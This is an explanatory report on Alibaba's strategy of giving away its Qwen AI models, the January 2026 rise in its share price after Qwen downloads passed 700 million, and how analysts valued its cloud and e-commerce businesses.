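# Alibaba's open-source AI strategy and the investor reaction of January 2026

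## What Alibaba said in January 2026, and the terms needed to follow it

Alibaba Group, founded in 1999 and based in Hangzhou, is a Chinese technology company whose main businesses are online shopping, fast delivery and cloud computing. Since 2023 it has also released many of its artificial-intelligence (AI) models, the Qwen family, as free downloads. On 13 January 2026 the company called this openness "a defining feature" of its approach to AI in 2025. A day earlier its New York shares had risen more than 10%, after reports that downloads of Qwen models had passed 700 million. Alibaba had by then pledged 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) to AI and cloud infrastructure over three years. Investors disagreed about whether giving models away would help it earn that money back.

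### The company and its models

Most of Alibaba's sales still come from shopping. Alibaba's *Fiscal Year 2026 Annual Report* (2026) cites a ranking by the research firm Analysys that puts the company first in the world among retail commerce businesses by the value of goods sold, chiefly through its Chinese sites Taobao and Tmall. Its delivery service, Taobao Instant Commerce (formerly Ele.me), brings meals, groceries and medicines to customers who increasingly expect them within half an hour. The cloud business rents out computing power, storage and software over the internet. The research firm Gartner ranked Alibaba fourth in the world in 2025 by revenue from renting basic computing infrastructure. In the three months to June 2026, the e-commerce division had revenue of 205.9 billion yuan and the cloud division 48.4 billion, according to Alibaba's *Announcement of the June Quarter 2026 Results*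 (2026). Both figures include some sales between Alibaba's divisions.

Qwen is the name of Alibaba's AI models. Many are large language models, which learn to produce text by training on very large amounts of it; others also handle images, sound or video. The name can be confusing because Alibaba also uses it for a consumer chatbot, the Qwen app, launched in November 2025. The 700 million downloads were of the models, not the app. Alibaba's research unit also has a different name, Tongyi Lab. TechNode (2026) reported in March that the company had brought its large models together under the Qwen brand.

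Training a model means adjusting numbers called parameters, or weights, until it performs well. A model has open weights when its developer lets anyone download the finished weights and run them. Alibaba and most of the press say "open source", which is not quite the same, since in ordinary software that term means publishing the code that programmers wrote. Alibaba's *Why Open Weight?* lists model parameters, documentation and evaluation tools among the things that openness makes public, but does not mention the training data. Alibaba releases many of its models under the Apache License 2.0, a standard software licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the material without a fee, for research or for business. Users have to keep the copyright notices, indicate what they changed and include the licence, but they need not publish anything they build on top.

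That freedom lets others make derivative models by training an open model further or converting it to another format. Most open models are shared through Hugging Face, a website where developers publish and download them, and the download figures in the January news come from there. *Alibaba's Open-Source AI Journey*, published on Alibaba's corporate news site Alizila, describes ModelScope, the company's own platform, as the largest open-source community platform in China. Reporters watch downloads and derivatives because they give some idea of which technologies developers are choosing to build on (Fortune, 2026).

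Alibaba also sells access to its models over the internet, which is called model-as-a-service. The model runs on Alibaba's machines, and customers send it requests and usually pay by the token, a small unit of text that the model reads or writes. In *Why Open Weight?* Alibaba says it offers its most capable models only through this service or its own tools. It gives safety as the reason, since a company that runs the model itself can monitor its use and enforce rules. Alibaba also has an obvious commercial reason to charge for its best models, which it does not mention there.

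### From the download figures to the share price

On Friday 9 January 2026 the consultancy AIBase reported, using data from Hugging Face, that Qwen's total downloads had passed 700 million. It also estimated that Qwen had more downloads in December than the next eight most popular model families combined. Xinhua's *Alibaba's Qwen leads global open-source AI community with 700 million downloads* (2026) names the developers of those eight: Meta, DeepSeek, OpenAI, Mistral, Nvidia, Zhipu AI, Moonshot and MiniMax. Google is not on the list, although Hugging Face later counted more downloads in 2026 for Google than for Meta.

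The South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper that Alibaba owns, reported the AIBase findings on Monday 12 January. Anusuya Lahiri reported them to American investors the same morning on the financial news site Benzinga. *Alibaba Cloud's Qwen Hits 700 Million Downloads, Developers Swarm* (Lahiri, 2026) gave Alibaba's share price as $157.61, up 4.4% in trading before the New York market opened. That is the price of one American depositary share, or ADS, the form in which Alibaba trades in New York. Each ADS stands for eight ordinary shares, so one ordinary share was worth a little under $20.

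Alibaba's shares had risen more than 10% by the end of the day, according to the Post's report of the following day, *Alibaba reaffirms open-source AI commitment as tech giant hails Qwen achievements*. The report places the jump after the download news, but that news may not have caused it. Lahiri's article, published on Monday, the day of the rise, also mentioned hopes that China would allow imports of Nvidia's H200 chips. The Post's report discloses that Alibaba owns the paper, which matters because the Post was an early source both for the download story and for the link between that story and the share price, though the download numbers came from AIBase and Hugging Face.

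### The statement of 13 January

Alibaba's statement, a review of the year by the staff of Alizila, followed on Tuesday. Alibaba Cloud keeps a copy on its website. Only a few paragraphs discuss openness. The rest covers the spending pledge, the flagship model Qwen3-Max, the Wan series of video generators, the Qwen app (30 million monthly users within 23 days of launch), smart glasses, a climate model that forecasts up to a year ahead, and software that looks for heart and artery disease in CT scans. Alibaba called openness "a defining feature" of its approach, but also wrote that it had accelerated its work on proprietary models, meaning those it keeps to itself. The Post went further in its opening sentence, describing a strategy "defined by" a commitment to open-source models. It also quoted Alibaba on "building with the community", a phrase that does not appear in Alibaba Cloud's copy.

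Alibaba said that releasing models openly instead of "gatekeeping capabilities" had helped developers and companies build faster and at lower cost. As evidence of adoption, it cited the 700 million downloads on Hugging Face and more than 180,000 derivative models "across 119 languages and dialects". Xinhua gives 119 as the number of languages and dialects that the Qwen family supports, so it is not a count of the languages in which people have built derivatives.

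Four examples accompany these figures. The best known is Cosmos-Reason1-7B, from the American chip company Nvidia. Nvidia took Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, an Alibaba model that handles both images and text, and trained it further (post-training) to reason about physical objects and space. NVIDIA's *Cosmos-Reason1*, the page that accompanies the download, describes the result as an open model with 7 billion parameters for robots and other machines that act on what they see. It is a derivative model in the strict sense, and a useful one for Alibaba to cite because Nvidia chose to build on Alibaba's model when it could have trained its own from scratch.

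In TinyZero, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley used a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters to cheaply reproduce what AI researchers call the "aha moment". This is when a model in training begins to check and revise its own reasoning without having seen examples of this. Alibaba's point was that open models let outside researchers explore a new technique quickly and without a large budget.

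The other two examples use what Alibaba called small language models, which need less computing power and so cost less to run. In Nigeria, the start-up Cereloop uses Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which has 1.5 billion parameters, to teach science and mathematics to students with limited internet access. In Vietnam, developers adapted Qwen2.5-3B to the nuances of Vietnamese to create Arcee-VyLinh.

All four projects are real uses of Qwen and support the claim that people build on it, but they are much weaker evidence about Alibaba's business. Each started from a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters or fewer, a generation behind the Qwen3 models that Alibaba was promoting elsewhere in the same statement. Alibaba did not say that Nvidia, Berkeley, Cereloop or the Vietnamese developers had paid it or rented its servers, and the licence would not require them to do either. The statement also contains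 no figure for AI revenue.

The figure of "nearly 400" open models, often quoted with the statement, comes from a separate article that Xinhua, China's state news agency, published on 13 January. Xinhua credited the figures to the Qwen team. The total is so high because Alibaba releases each generation in many sizes and in specialised versions for tasks such as writing software or interpreting images. Lahiri says the sizes range from about 600 million to tens of billions of parameters. By August 2026 the company counted more than 460 open models.

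### What it means to re-rate a stock

On Wednesday 14 January, Benzinga published a second article by the same writer, *Why Alibaba's Open-Source AI Strategy Is Winning Big*. Lahiri (2026) wrote that adoption of Qwen was surging and that analysts were re-rating the stock. The only analyst Lahiri names is Charlene Liu of the bank HSBC, whose comment was a sales forecast rather than a re-rating. Liu had written the previous Friday that Alibaba's cloud business could sustain its revenue growth as long as demand for AI remained strong.

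Investors often express a share price as a multiple of the company's earnings or sales. A re-rating is a change in the multiple they are willing to pay. Suppose a company earns $8 a share and investors pay 15 times earnings, or $120. If earnings rise to $10 and the multiple stays at 15, the price rises to $150 without a re-rating. If earnings stay at $8 and the multiple rises to 20, the price rises to $160 because of a re-rating. An analyst's price target, the price the analyst expects the share to reach, usually within twelve months, can rise for either reason. A higher target alone therefore doesn't show that the analyst has re-rated the company.

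Some analysts prefer a sum-of-the-parts valuation, valuing each business separately and adding up the results. The choice of method matters a good deal for Alibaba. In the June quarter of 2026, its e-commerce division made a profit of 39.7 billion yuan and its cloud division made 5.6 billion, while the division that develops models and runs the Qwen app lost 13.9 billion. If an analyst applies a single multiple to the whole group's profit, the AI division's loss lowers the valuation, whereas an analyst who values the parts separately can give the cloud business a high valuation based on its growth.

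Those profits are given as adjusted EBITA, Alibaba's preferred measure. This is earnings before interest, tax and amortisation (the gradual writing-off of intangible assets), and it also excludes certain other items such as share-based pay. The adjustments can be large. The group's adjusted EBITA in that quarter was 27.3 billion yuan, while its income from operations was 15.2 billion. The difference came from 3.0 billion of share-based pay, 0.7 billion of amortisation and 8.5 billion of other items, chiefly a write-down of goodwill and a provision for a European Commission fine.

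Free cash flow shows how much cash the company is using, which neither of those figures does. It is the cash that a company's operations bring in, minus capital expenditure, with a few small adjustments. Capital expenditure is spending on things that last for years, which for Alibaba now means mainly chips, servers and data centres. Accountants spread that cost over the life of the equipment, so it reduces reported profit gradually, but the company spends the cash immediately. In the June quarter, Alibaba's operations brought in 22.9 billion yuan, its capital expenditure was 67.7 billion, and its free cash flow was minus 44.7 billion.

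External cloud revenue is what Alibaba's cloud division earns from customers outside the group. Alibaba's own shopping sites and apps also use its cloud, but their payments only move money between divisions, so external revenue is a better test than total revenue of whether outsiders are paying. Telecompaper's *Alibaba revenue jumps 10% in September quarter on AI cloud growth* reports that the division's total revenue grew 53% in the quarter to September 2026 and its external revenue grew 64%.

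### Where readers of the news parted

The figures in the January reports could all be accurate and still not justify a 10% rise in Alibaba's value. Much depends on whether downloads mean use, since a developer can download a model and never run it. The totals also vary by source. In August 2026 Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 derivatives, while Hugging Face had found 151,448, according to The Next Web's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model*.

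Even heavy use of an open model may not bring Alibaba revenue, because anyone can run the model on their own machines or on a competitor's cloud. Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, has said that the company makes its money from the cloud and not from AI directly. Lahiri quotes him describing the customers as people who run AI and "happen to want to use Alibaba Cloud". Optimists expect a great many users to make that choice, but sceptics see relying on it as the strategy's weak point.

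Cloud revenue can grow quickly without repaying a 380 billion yuan investment, particularly if customers pay low prices or the equipment soon needs replacing.

Investors also had to judge whether the models would stay open. Alibaba already offered its most capable models only through a paid service. Pressure to show a return might lead it to restrict more models in the same way, which could drive away the developers whose downloads had made the news. In August 2026, however, Alibaba released the weights of its flagship model, Qwen3.8-Max.

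## Alibaba's case: free models bring customers to its cloud

Joe Tsai, Alibaba's co-founder and chairman, described free models as a way to sell cloud computing in May 2024, nine months before the company announced its 380 billion yuan investment. In remarks that Alibaba Cloud published, he told a J.P. Morgan conference in Shanghai that people who use open models "also need computing power", and added, "That's how we can grow our cloud computing revenue." Tsai has repeated the argument many times since, including at the University of Hong Kong in November 2025 and at the World Governments Summit in Dubai in February 2026. Eddie Wu, the chief executive, makes a more ambitious version of the argument. Much of the practical detail comes from Zhou Jingren, the chief technology officer of Alibaba Cloud, who was the main decision-maker on open models.

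### From a download to a cloud bill

Tsai said in Hong Kong that the true measure of AI's success is how widely people use it, not how sophisticated the models are, according to HKU Business School's *Alibaba Chairman Joe Tsai Spoke at Edward K Y Chen Distinguished Lecture*. A free model spreads more easily than a paid one, partly because nobody has to approve a budget for it. Zhou told the Chinese outlet LatePost in April 2025 that companies can try a free model in their business without hesitation, according to Pandaily's translation of the interview in *The Mind Behind Qwen3*.

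Engineers who adopt a model train it further on their company's documents, write software around it and learn where it fails. Much of that work is specific to the model, so their next project will probably start from the same one. Fortune describes a cycle in which more developers produce more derivative models, which attract more users. A year earlier, in a citation that Alibaba (2025) reproduced, the magazine's editors predicted that developers trained on Qwen "will likely join Alibaba's cloud ecosystem", but they gave no figures for how many had done so.

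Once downloaded, the model needs computing power for every request, and a free licence does not reduce the amount. As a rule of thumb, a language model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for every token it produces. A model with 32 billion parameters therefore needs about 64 billion operations per token, or 32 trillion for an answer of 500 tokens.

Wu expects the demand to become enormous. In a September 2025 speech in Hangzhou, translated in full by Geopolitechs in *Alibaba CEO*, he called large models the next operating system and the AI cloud the next computer. He predicted that each person might one day have dozens or hundreds of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) working around the clock, and that only five or six cloud platforms worldwide would be large enough to supply them. Alibaba wants Qwen to be the "Android" of this period. Google gives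 Android away to phone makers, and the phones bring people to its search engine, where it earns its money.

Some of the people running Qwen will rent the computers from Alibaba Cloud. In Hong Kong, Tsai compared them to hotel guests, who could build a place to stay but would rather rent a room and pay for extras. Kevin Xu, who runs the technology hedge fund Interconnected Capital and used to work at the software platform GitHub, thinks most people do not want to install, update and debug an open-source product themselves. A company with its own servers also has to buy enough for its busiest hour and leave many idle at night, while a cloud provider can share the same machines among many customers. Zhou adds that businesses need guarantees of speed and stability before they trust a model with important work.

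Alibaba also sells storage, databases and security to companies that run AI models. An insurer that wants a model to answer questions about its policies, for example, has to store the documents, find the relevant passages for each question, and keep outsiders away from customer records. Forrester, a research firm, lists Alibaba products for the first two jobs: faster storage, and databases that can search text and images by meaning, so that a model can look things up before it answers. For the third, a presentation by Alibaba Cloud shows firewalls and protection against attacks, sold on top of the same infrastructure. These products may matter more to Alibaba than the computing itself, because they make it harder for customers to switch clouds. A customer can copy an open model to another cloud quite easily, since the weights are only files, but moving a database and the security rules around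 it is slow and risky.

Most of this would be true of any company's popular open model. The step specific to Alibaba is that users choose its cloud over another, and this is the weakest part of the company's case.

### Why hundreds of models and not one

A model has to fit in the memory of the machine that runs it. Developers commonly store each parameter in 16 bits, or two bytes, so a model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes. They can compress it to about 4 bits per parameter, but this lowers its quality somewhat. The table shows the calculated memory requirements for four of the eight Qwen3 models Alibaba released in April 2025, along with the uses Zhou suggested for them.

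| Parameters | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits | Zhou's suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 8 GB | 2 GB | Phones |
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB | Personal computers and cars |
| 32 billion | 64 GB | 16 GB | Large-scale use by companies |
| 235 billion | 470 GB | about 118 GB | None given |

The smallest Qwen3 model has 0.6 billion parameters. The largest has 235 billion and uses a design called mixture of experts, in which only part of the model processes each token. All its parameters have to be in memory, but only 22 billion are active at a time, so the amount of computation per token is closer to that of a much smaller model. This design might suit a company that has plenty of memory and wants fast answers. A carmaker that wants voice commands to work in a tunnel, without an internet connection, would need a smaller model that can run in the car.

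Alibaba has released open models for different tasks as well as different machines. Its first, in August 2023, handled text. By the end of that month the company had added one that also interprets images, and in December it added one for audio, according to Alizila. Versions for mathematics and computer code followed, and in February 2025 Alibaba released a video generator, Wan2.1, in two sizes. Zhou said that Alibaba had released a version of Wan small enough for consumer graphics cards because many developers do not have large servers. A small model trained mainly on code can also be cheaper for programmers than a large general-purpose one.

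Six sizes, each in a raw version for further training and a version tuned to follow instructions, make twelve models, not counting any for code or images. In September 2024 Alibaba released 100 models of the Qwen2.5 generation at once. By November 2026 Tsai was counting more than 470 open Qwen models, according to 胡 (2026) in *蔡崇信最新发声：模型开源才能创造可持续、普惠的时代智能*. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes Qwen as a family that developers reused as a component in many settings, and whose influence did not depend on any one version.

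The range of model sizes brings in developers whom a single large model would exclude, but some sizes bring in less cloud revenue than others. A model that runs on a phone needs no rented server, so Alibaba can gain from it only indirectly, if the developer later wants a larger model or if the phone sends its harder requests to the cloud. Wu expects it to become common for models on many kinds of device to work with the cloud in this way.

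### The models Alibaba charges for

Alibaba launched Qwen3-Max, its first model with a trillion parameters, in September 2025 and sold it only as a service. In 2026 it did the same with Qwen3.6-Plus, which is aimed at programmers, and Qwen3.5-Omni, which handles text, images, audio and video. Hwang reported for the Korean site DigitalToday that Alibaba had released the previous Omni model openly.

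The free and paid models complement each other reasonably well. The free models make the Qwen name familiar, and a developer can learn on one, use it for routine work and send only the difficult requests to the paid flagship. No other cloud has the weights of Alibaba's proprietary models, so customers who want those models have to use Alibaba's servers.

In August 2026, Alibaba combined the two approaches with Qwen3.8-Max. It began selling access a week before it planned to publish the weights, charging 12 yuan per million input tokens and 36 yuan per million output tokens in China, according to *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models* (Zhang, 2026). At those prices, a million requests of 2,000 tokens each, with answers of 500 tokens, would cost 42,000 yuan, or about $6,000. A firm running the model itself would need about 4.8 terabytes of memory to hold its 2.4 trillion parameters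 at 16 bits each, or 1.2 terabytes at 4 bits. That gives most firms a strong reason to pay by the token even when the weights are free.

### The economics of complements

Two products are complements if a lower price for one increases demand for the other, as with printers and ink. A firm that sells ink gains when printers become cheap, and may even want to give them away. The programmer Joel Spolsky called this strategy "commoditising your complement" in 2002. Alibaba gives away its models to increase demand for its cloud services.

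In *Some Simple Economics of Open Source* (2002), the economists Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole wrote that a company should release its software if it would gain more profit on the complementary product than it would lose by no longer selling the software. They thought firms behind the leader in the software would be most tempted to do this, since they have less to lose. Harry Shum, a former senior executive at Microsoft, said more bluntly, in a remark that LatePost read to Zhou, that the company in first place keeps its product closed and the one in second place opens it.

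Two of Alibaba's arguments imply that it gives up little by offering free models. Tsai said in Dubai that China's market for software subscriptions never fully matured, and that paying to use an AI model over the internet "has never been a primary business model" (Business Today, 2026). If Chinese customers were never going to pay much for models, Alibaba loses little by not charging them. Zhou expects open technology at least to catch up with closed technology, as he says happened with Android and with Spark, a program for processing large amounts of data. A company that keeps its model closed would then lose its pricing power anyway, and would have no community of developers. Both arguments are plausible for smaller models, but they fit less well with Alibaba's decision to charge for Qwen3-Max, which suggests that it thought some customers would pay.

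Lerner and Tirole's condition explains why a company might release a model, but not why that company, rather than a competitor, should earn the extra profit. In *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986), David Teece argued that when a product is easy to copy, the profits tend to go to whoever owns the complementary assets, the other things customers need to use it, such as factories, distribution or technical support. The British company EMI introduced the CT scanner but within a few years lost the market to competitors, including General Electric, that were better at selling and servicing the machines and training hospital staff. An open licence makes copying legal and free, so Alibaba has deliberately made itself dependent on complementary assets for its return.

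Teece also distinguished generic assets, which anyone can buy, from specialised ones, which work best with a particular product. If rented AI chips are generic, competition will push their price down and the model's owner will have no advantage in renting them out. Alibaba has an advantage if its cloud can run Qwen more cheaply or reliably than other clouds.

### How many customers would repay a model: an illustration

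To recover the cost of training a free model through its cloud, Alibaba needs enough of the firms that adopt the model to rent its servers. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model costs $10 million to train and 1,000 firms adopt it. Some of them rent servers from Alibaba, and each spends $200,000 a year for three years that it would not otherwise have spent there. If Alibaba keeps 20% of this after paying for chips, electricity and staff, each renting firm contributes $200,000 × 20% × 3, or $120,000. Alibaba then needs 84 such firms, or 8.4% of adopters, to recover the $10 million.

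| Assumption | Profit per renting firm | Share of adopters that must rent |
|---|---|---|
| Base case | $120,000 | 8.4% |
| Margin of 10% | $60,000 | 16.7% |
| Half the renters would have come anyway | $60,000 | 16.7% |
| Customers leave after one year | $40,000 | 25% |
| All three changes together | $10,000 | 100% |

The strategy is attractive because, in the base case, few adopters need to become customers. Training is a fixed cost, so if 10,000 firms adopted the model, fewer than 1% would have to rent Alibaba's cloud computing to cover it. But if three assumptions were each only somewhat worse, every adopter would have to become a customer, and all three changes are plausible. The profit margin could be low, since the cloud division's adjusted EBITA was about 12% of its revenue in the June quarter of 2026, although the margin on an additional customer may differ from this average. AI models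 also become outdated quickly, and many Chinese firms that use Qwen may already have been Alibaba Cloud customers.

The calculation is unfair to Alibaba in one respect, because it counts the whole cost of training against the cloud business. Alibaba also uses its models in its shopping sites and the Qwen app, and would presumably train many of them even if it released none. Once a model exists, releasing it costs Alibaba only the revenue it could have earned by selling it.

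### Other reasons for openness

Alibaba also hopes outsiders will improve its models. Cao reports in *Alibaba strengthens commitment to open-source development of AI models* that Lin Junyang, then in charge of Qwen's open-source work, wrote in 2024 that the community had "given us a lot of feedback". Outside researchers also test ideas at their own expense. Alibaba says teams at Stanford and the University of Washington used Qwen to develop high-performing models for under $50. The benefit is real but hard to measure, because Alibaba learns only what users choose to publish.

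The evidence for a recruitment motive is weaker. Zhou said that openness lets more talented people around the world help develop the technology, but this refers to outside contributors, not hires. Openness probably helps with hiring too, since researchers like their work to be visible, though visibility also helps competitors find them. When LatePost asked Zhou about key technical staff who had left for companies such as ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, he replied that such movement was normal.

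Tsai often speaks about small firms and poorer countries. At a conference in Wuzhen in November 2026, he said that open models reduce development costs for small and medium-sized companies and are especially valuable for less widely spoken languages and developing countries (凤凰网, *蔡崇信：AI只有开源开放，才能普惠普及*, 2026). Alibaba's favourite example is Univa, a South Korean start-up with 15 employees, which cut its costs by 30% by using Qwen. Helping such firms also benefits Alibaba's business if some of them grow and need more computing power.

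Openness also improves Alibaba's standing abroad, particularly with governments that worry about depending on foreign technology. In Turin in October 2026, Tsai told a European audience that open source was "the only way to go" if they wanted control over their own AI (Constantin, 2026, *Joe Tsai*, headline). A government may be wary of sending its data to a Chinese company's servers, but it can download a Chinese model and run it on its own servers. That makes Qwen easier to accept, but it also lets the government use Qwen without paying Alibaba.

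### What if customers run Qwen somewhere else?

In Dubai, Tsai told governments that they could put an open model on their own infrastructure, and that what they did with it afterwards would "have nothing to do with the original open source model maker", according to Gulf News' *WGS 2026*. Other cloud companies can also offer Qwen to their customers without paying to train it.

Tsai replies that openness favours what he calls full-stack companies, which own the chips, the cloud, the models and the applications. At the same summit, he said that a company that only develops models struggles to earn money from one it gives away, while a company like Alibaba or Google can earn it elsewhere in the stack (Alibaba, *Joe Tsai on the Future of Open-Source AI*, 2026). He said Alibaba was already doing so, because people were training and running models on its infrastructure. In Paris four months later,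 he said the company was investing across the whole AI industry rather than betting on one part of it (Ye, *‘We’re all in’*, 2026). This is a kind of insurance, because if competition makes models nearly worthless and the profits move to chips or cloud services, Alibaba will still have businesses there.

This argument explains well why Alibaba can afford to offer free models when a start-up might not. It is less convincing about rival clouds, because Amazon and Tencent also own data centres and can sell storage and security to anyone who runs Qwen on them. Alibaba still needs to give customers a reason to prefer its own servers.

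Free models could bring Alibaba cloud customers partly because of its size in China. The research firm Omdia puts Alibaba Cloud's share of the Chinese market at about 36%. If Qwen's users there chose cloud providers in the same proportions as everyone else, Alibaba would receive about that share of their spending without any special loyalty. Outside China its share is much smaller, so more of the benefit would go to other cloud providers.

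Engineering could also give Alibaba Cloud an advantage. Zhou argues that models and cloud systems have to develop together, because training decisions affect how much a model costs to run. Alibaba also designs its own chips. If this work makes Qwen noticeably cheaper on Alibaba Cloud, then the cloud is a specialised asset in Teece's sense and the strategy is sound. But Zhou also said that Qwen3 supported vLLM and SGLang from the day of its release. These widely used free programs run models efficiently on anyone's servers. Alibaba has to support them if it wants developers to adopt Qwen, but doing so gives away some of the advantage it hopes to have.

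Alibaba's cloud also offers the open models of its competitor DeepSeek, so Alibaba would earn something from free models even if it never trained one. Asked whether the cloud would suffer if Qwen fell behind, Zhou said a weak model would make the cloud's AI services less valuable. He may be right, but customers who can rent DeepSeek's model from Alibaba have less reason to care how good Qwen is.

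The tension is sharpest in Europe. In Turin, Tsai urged Europeans to train and run models on local infrastructure and praised the new European companies that rent out AI chips, according to 凤凰网's *阿里巴巴蔡崇信：开源是欧洲发展AI的最佳选择* (2026). Alibaba has announced data centres in France and the Netherlands and could compete for some of that work. But Tsai was advising Europe on how to avoid dependence on either the United States or China, and a customer who followed that advice would be unlikely to rent from Alibaba.

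In August 2026, 钛媒体's *当开源大模型开始谈分成* reported that Alibaba had begun to try a more direct solution: Qwen3.8-Max came with revenue-sharing terms, which would let the company earn something from an open model even when it runs on someone else's machines.

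## The investors' cases for and against a higher valuation

In January 2026, optimists argued that the market was valuing Alibaba as a retailer and putting very little value on its fast-growing AI infrastructure business. Doubters pointed to the collapse in its retail profit and to its heavy spending on data centres whose returns were still unknown. Many analysts accepted both arguments, recommending the shares while cutting their profit forecasts.

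### The case for valuing Alibaba as an AI company

Morgan Stanley was among the first to change its mind. TheFly reported that in February 2025 the bank upgraded the shares to Overweight, meaning it expected them to outperform, and admitted that it had underestimated demand for AI in Alibaba's cloud. Its analyst expected cloud revenue to double in three years, growing about 26% a year, and valued the cloud business alone at $100 per share in an optimistic scenario. Fortune (2025) reported that by September Gary Yu and colleagues at the bank were writing that Alibaba had "China's best AI enabler thesis". An enabler is a company that supplies what others need to use AI.

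The bank returned to the phrase on 8 January 2026 in a long study of Chinese AI. According to Wallstreetcn's *Morgan Stanley* (2026), a summary on a Chinese financial news site, the analysts described China as countering other countries' closed systems with open models. They expected China's cloud AI market to reach $50 billion by 2027. However, they preferred Alibaba because it owns both Qwen and a large cloud, and can use both in its own businesses, such as shopping and the workplace app DingTalk. They described the whole Chinese industry as open, so openness did not explain why Alibaba would earn more from AI than its Chinese rivals.

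Jiong Shao of Barclays made a similar argument the same week, calling Alibaba the only Chinese cloud company with a leading position at every level from infrastructure to models. Shao expected cloud growth to accelerate for a ninth straight quarter and thought current forecasts might be too low, according to Wallstreetcn's *Alibaba Q4 Earnings Preview* (2026).

Charlene Liu's forecast at HSBC depended on demand for AI staying strong, which seemed a safe assumption in the short run. Eddie Wu had told investors in November that orders were growing faster than Alibaba could install servers, so a modest fall in demand would have shortened the backlog before it reduced sales. But the period that matters for data centres is ten years, and the main thing an investor has to judge is whether demand will stay strong for that long.

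Thomas Chong of the investment bank Jefferies named Alibaba a top pick for 2026 on 8 January, citing its opportunities in AI and cloud computing. He also trimmed his price target slightly, according to Insider Monkey's *Why Jefferies Still Sees Alibaba Group Holding Limited (BABA) as a Compelling Buy*. TipRanks' *Top Jefferies Analyst Reaffirms Buy on Alibaba Stock (BABA)* covered an earlier note in which Chong had used the same label, so the news that Qwen had passed 700 million downloads did not prompt his choice.

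### A sum-of-the-parts valuation, worked through

CMB International's *Quick commerce investment peaked out; accelerating AI adoption* (10 October 2025) is one of the most complete published sum-of-the-parts valuations of Alibaba. CMB International is a Hong Kong brokerage and a subsidiary of China Merchants Bank.

CMB forecast that Alibaba's Chinese e-commerce business would make an after-tax profit (adjusted EBITA less 20% tax) of $21.3 billion in the year to March 2028. It valued the business at 12 times that profit, or $255 billion. Because the profit was two years away, CMB discounted this value at 11% a year, reducing it to $207 billion, or $88.50 for each of the 2,342 million ADSs.

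Alibaba's cloud business still made little profit, so CMB valued it on revenue. It forecast cloud revenue of $28.1 billion for the year to March 2027, multiplied that by 7.5 and discounted the result by one year to arrive at $190 billion, or $81 per ADS.

| Part of Alibaba | CMB's method | Value per ADS |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese e-commerce, including delivery | 12 times after-tax profit | $88.5 |
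| Cloud | 7.5 times sales | $81.0 |
| International e-commerce | 1.5 times sales | $13.9 |
| All other businesses | 1 times sales | $14.9 |
| Stakes in other companies | Estimated value, less 30% | $11.1 |
| Total | | $209.4 |

The stakes are mainly Alibaba's 33% of Ant Group, the payments company. CMB took off 30% because investors usually pay less for shares they own through another company. But CMB added nothing for Alibaba's cash and other liquid investments, which came to about $34 per ADS at the end of September before subtracting debt.

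The cloud business makes up 39% of CMB's valuation, though it brought in only about 16% of the group's revenue in the September quarter. Its value depends heavily on the multiple. If CMB had valued the cloud at 12 times after-tax profit, as it did the shopping sites, and assumed a 9% profit margin, the cloud would have been worth about $9 per ADS instead of $81. Analysts who asked whether Alibaba was a retailer or an AI company were arguing about which multiple to use.

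The next table changes CMB's assumptions about the cloud and keeps the other $128.40 unchanged. CMB expected cloud revenue to grow about 30% a year, and the growth rows vary that rate for two years. A sales multiple doesn't directly account for margins, so the last three rows use 30 times after-tax profit instead. That multiple is only illustrative, and these rows use the same 20% tax rate.

| Assumption about the cloud | Cloud, per ADS | Total, per ADS |
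|---|---|---|
| As CMB published it | $81 | $209 |
| Growth of 20% a year | $69 | $197 |
| Growth of 40% a year | $94 | $222 |
| Multiple of 5 times sales | $54 | $182 |
| Margin of 9%, at 30 times profit | $23 | $152 |
| Margin of 20%, at 30 times profit | $52 | $180 |
| Margin of 30%, at 30 times profit | $78 | $206 |

Faster or slower growth over two years changes the total by $12 or $13, much less than raising the margin from 9% to 20% would. To justify CMB's $81 at 30 times profit, the cloud would need a margin of about 31%, more than three times the margin it was earning. Analysts who value the cloud at 7.5 times sales are therefore assuming either much higher margins or growth that continues well beyond 2027.

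The shares cost about $151 before the January jump. An investor who accepted the rest of CMB's table was paying roughly $23 of that for the cloud, close to the value in the row where the cloud's margin never improves. That supported the optimists' case, if they were right about retail. JPMorgan went further in March, arguing that the share price seemed to cover only the Chinese e-commerce business, according to Stock News' *JPMorgan Reiterates Overweight Rating on Alibaba-W*.

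Similar total valuations can rest on quite different views of Alibaba's individual businesses. Stock News' *CITIC Securities Maintains "Buy" Rating on Alibaba-W (09988)* (2025) reported that CITIC Securities, a Chinese broker, reached $206 in November while valuing the cloud business at only 5 times sales. It valued e-commerce at 10 times profit and fast delivery at zero. Delivery was losing billions, and valuing it at zero kept those losses from reducing the total. CITIC was more cautious than CMB about the cloud and probably more generous about retail.

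### How Morningstar reached $267

Chelsey Tam, who covers Alibaba for the research firm Morningstar, estimates a "fair value" from long-term forecasts of what the company will earn and spend. She made her largest revision on 26 September 2025, raising the fair value by 49%, from $179 to $267 per ADS, after Alibaba said it would spend more than the 380 billion yuan it had promised (Tam, 2025, *Alibaba*).

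Tam now assumed that capital expenditure would average 15% of revenue over the next three years. More servers would give Alibaba more computing power to sell, so Tam raised the cloud revenue forecasts for the coming decade by an average of 11%. The profit forecasts rose slightly more, by 12%, because Tam expected AI services to have higher margins than the rest of the cloud business.

Those changes explain only part of the increase. If the valuation had risen 12%, in line with profit, it would have gone from $179 to about $200. Most of the other $67 must have come from two other changes. Tam became more optimistic about the years after the detailed forecast, citing demand for AI, and cut the discount on Alibaba's long-term investments from 30% to 10%, so $100 of such investments counts as $90 instead of $70. Tam justified the smaller discount by noting that Alibaba had been selling stakes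 outside its main businesses, paying larger dividends and buying back shares, none of which has much to do with AI.

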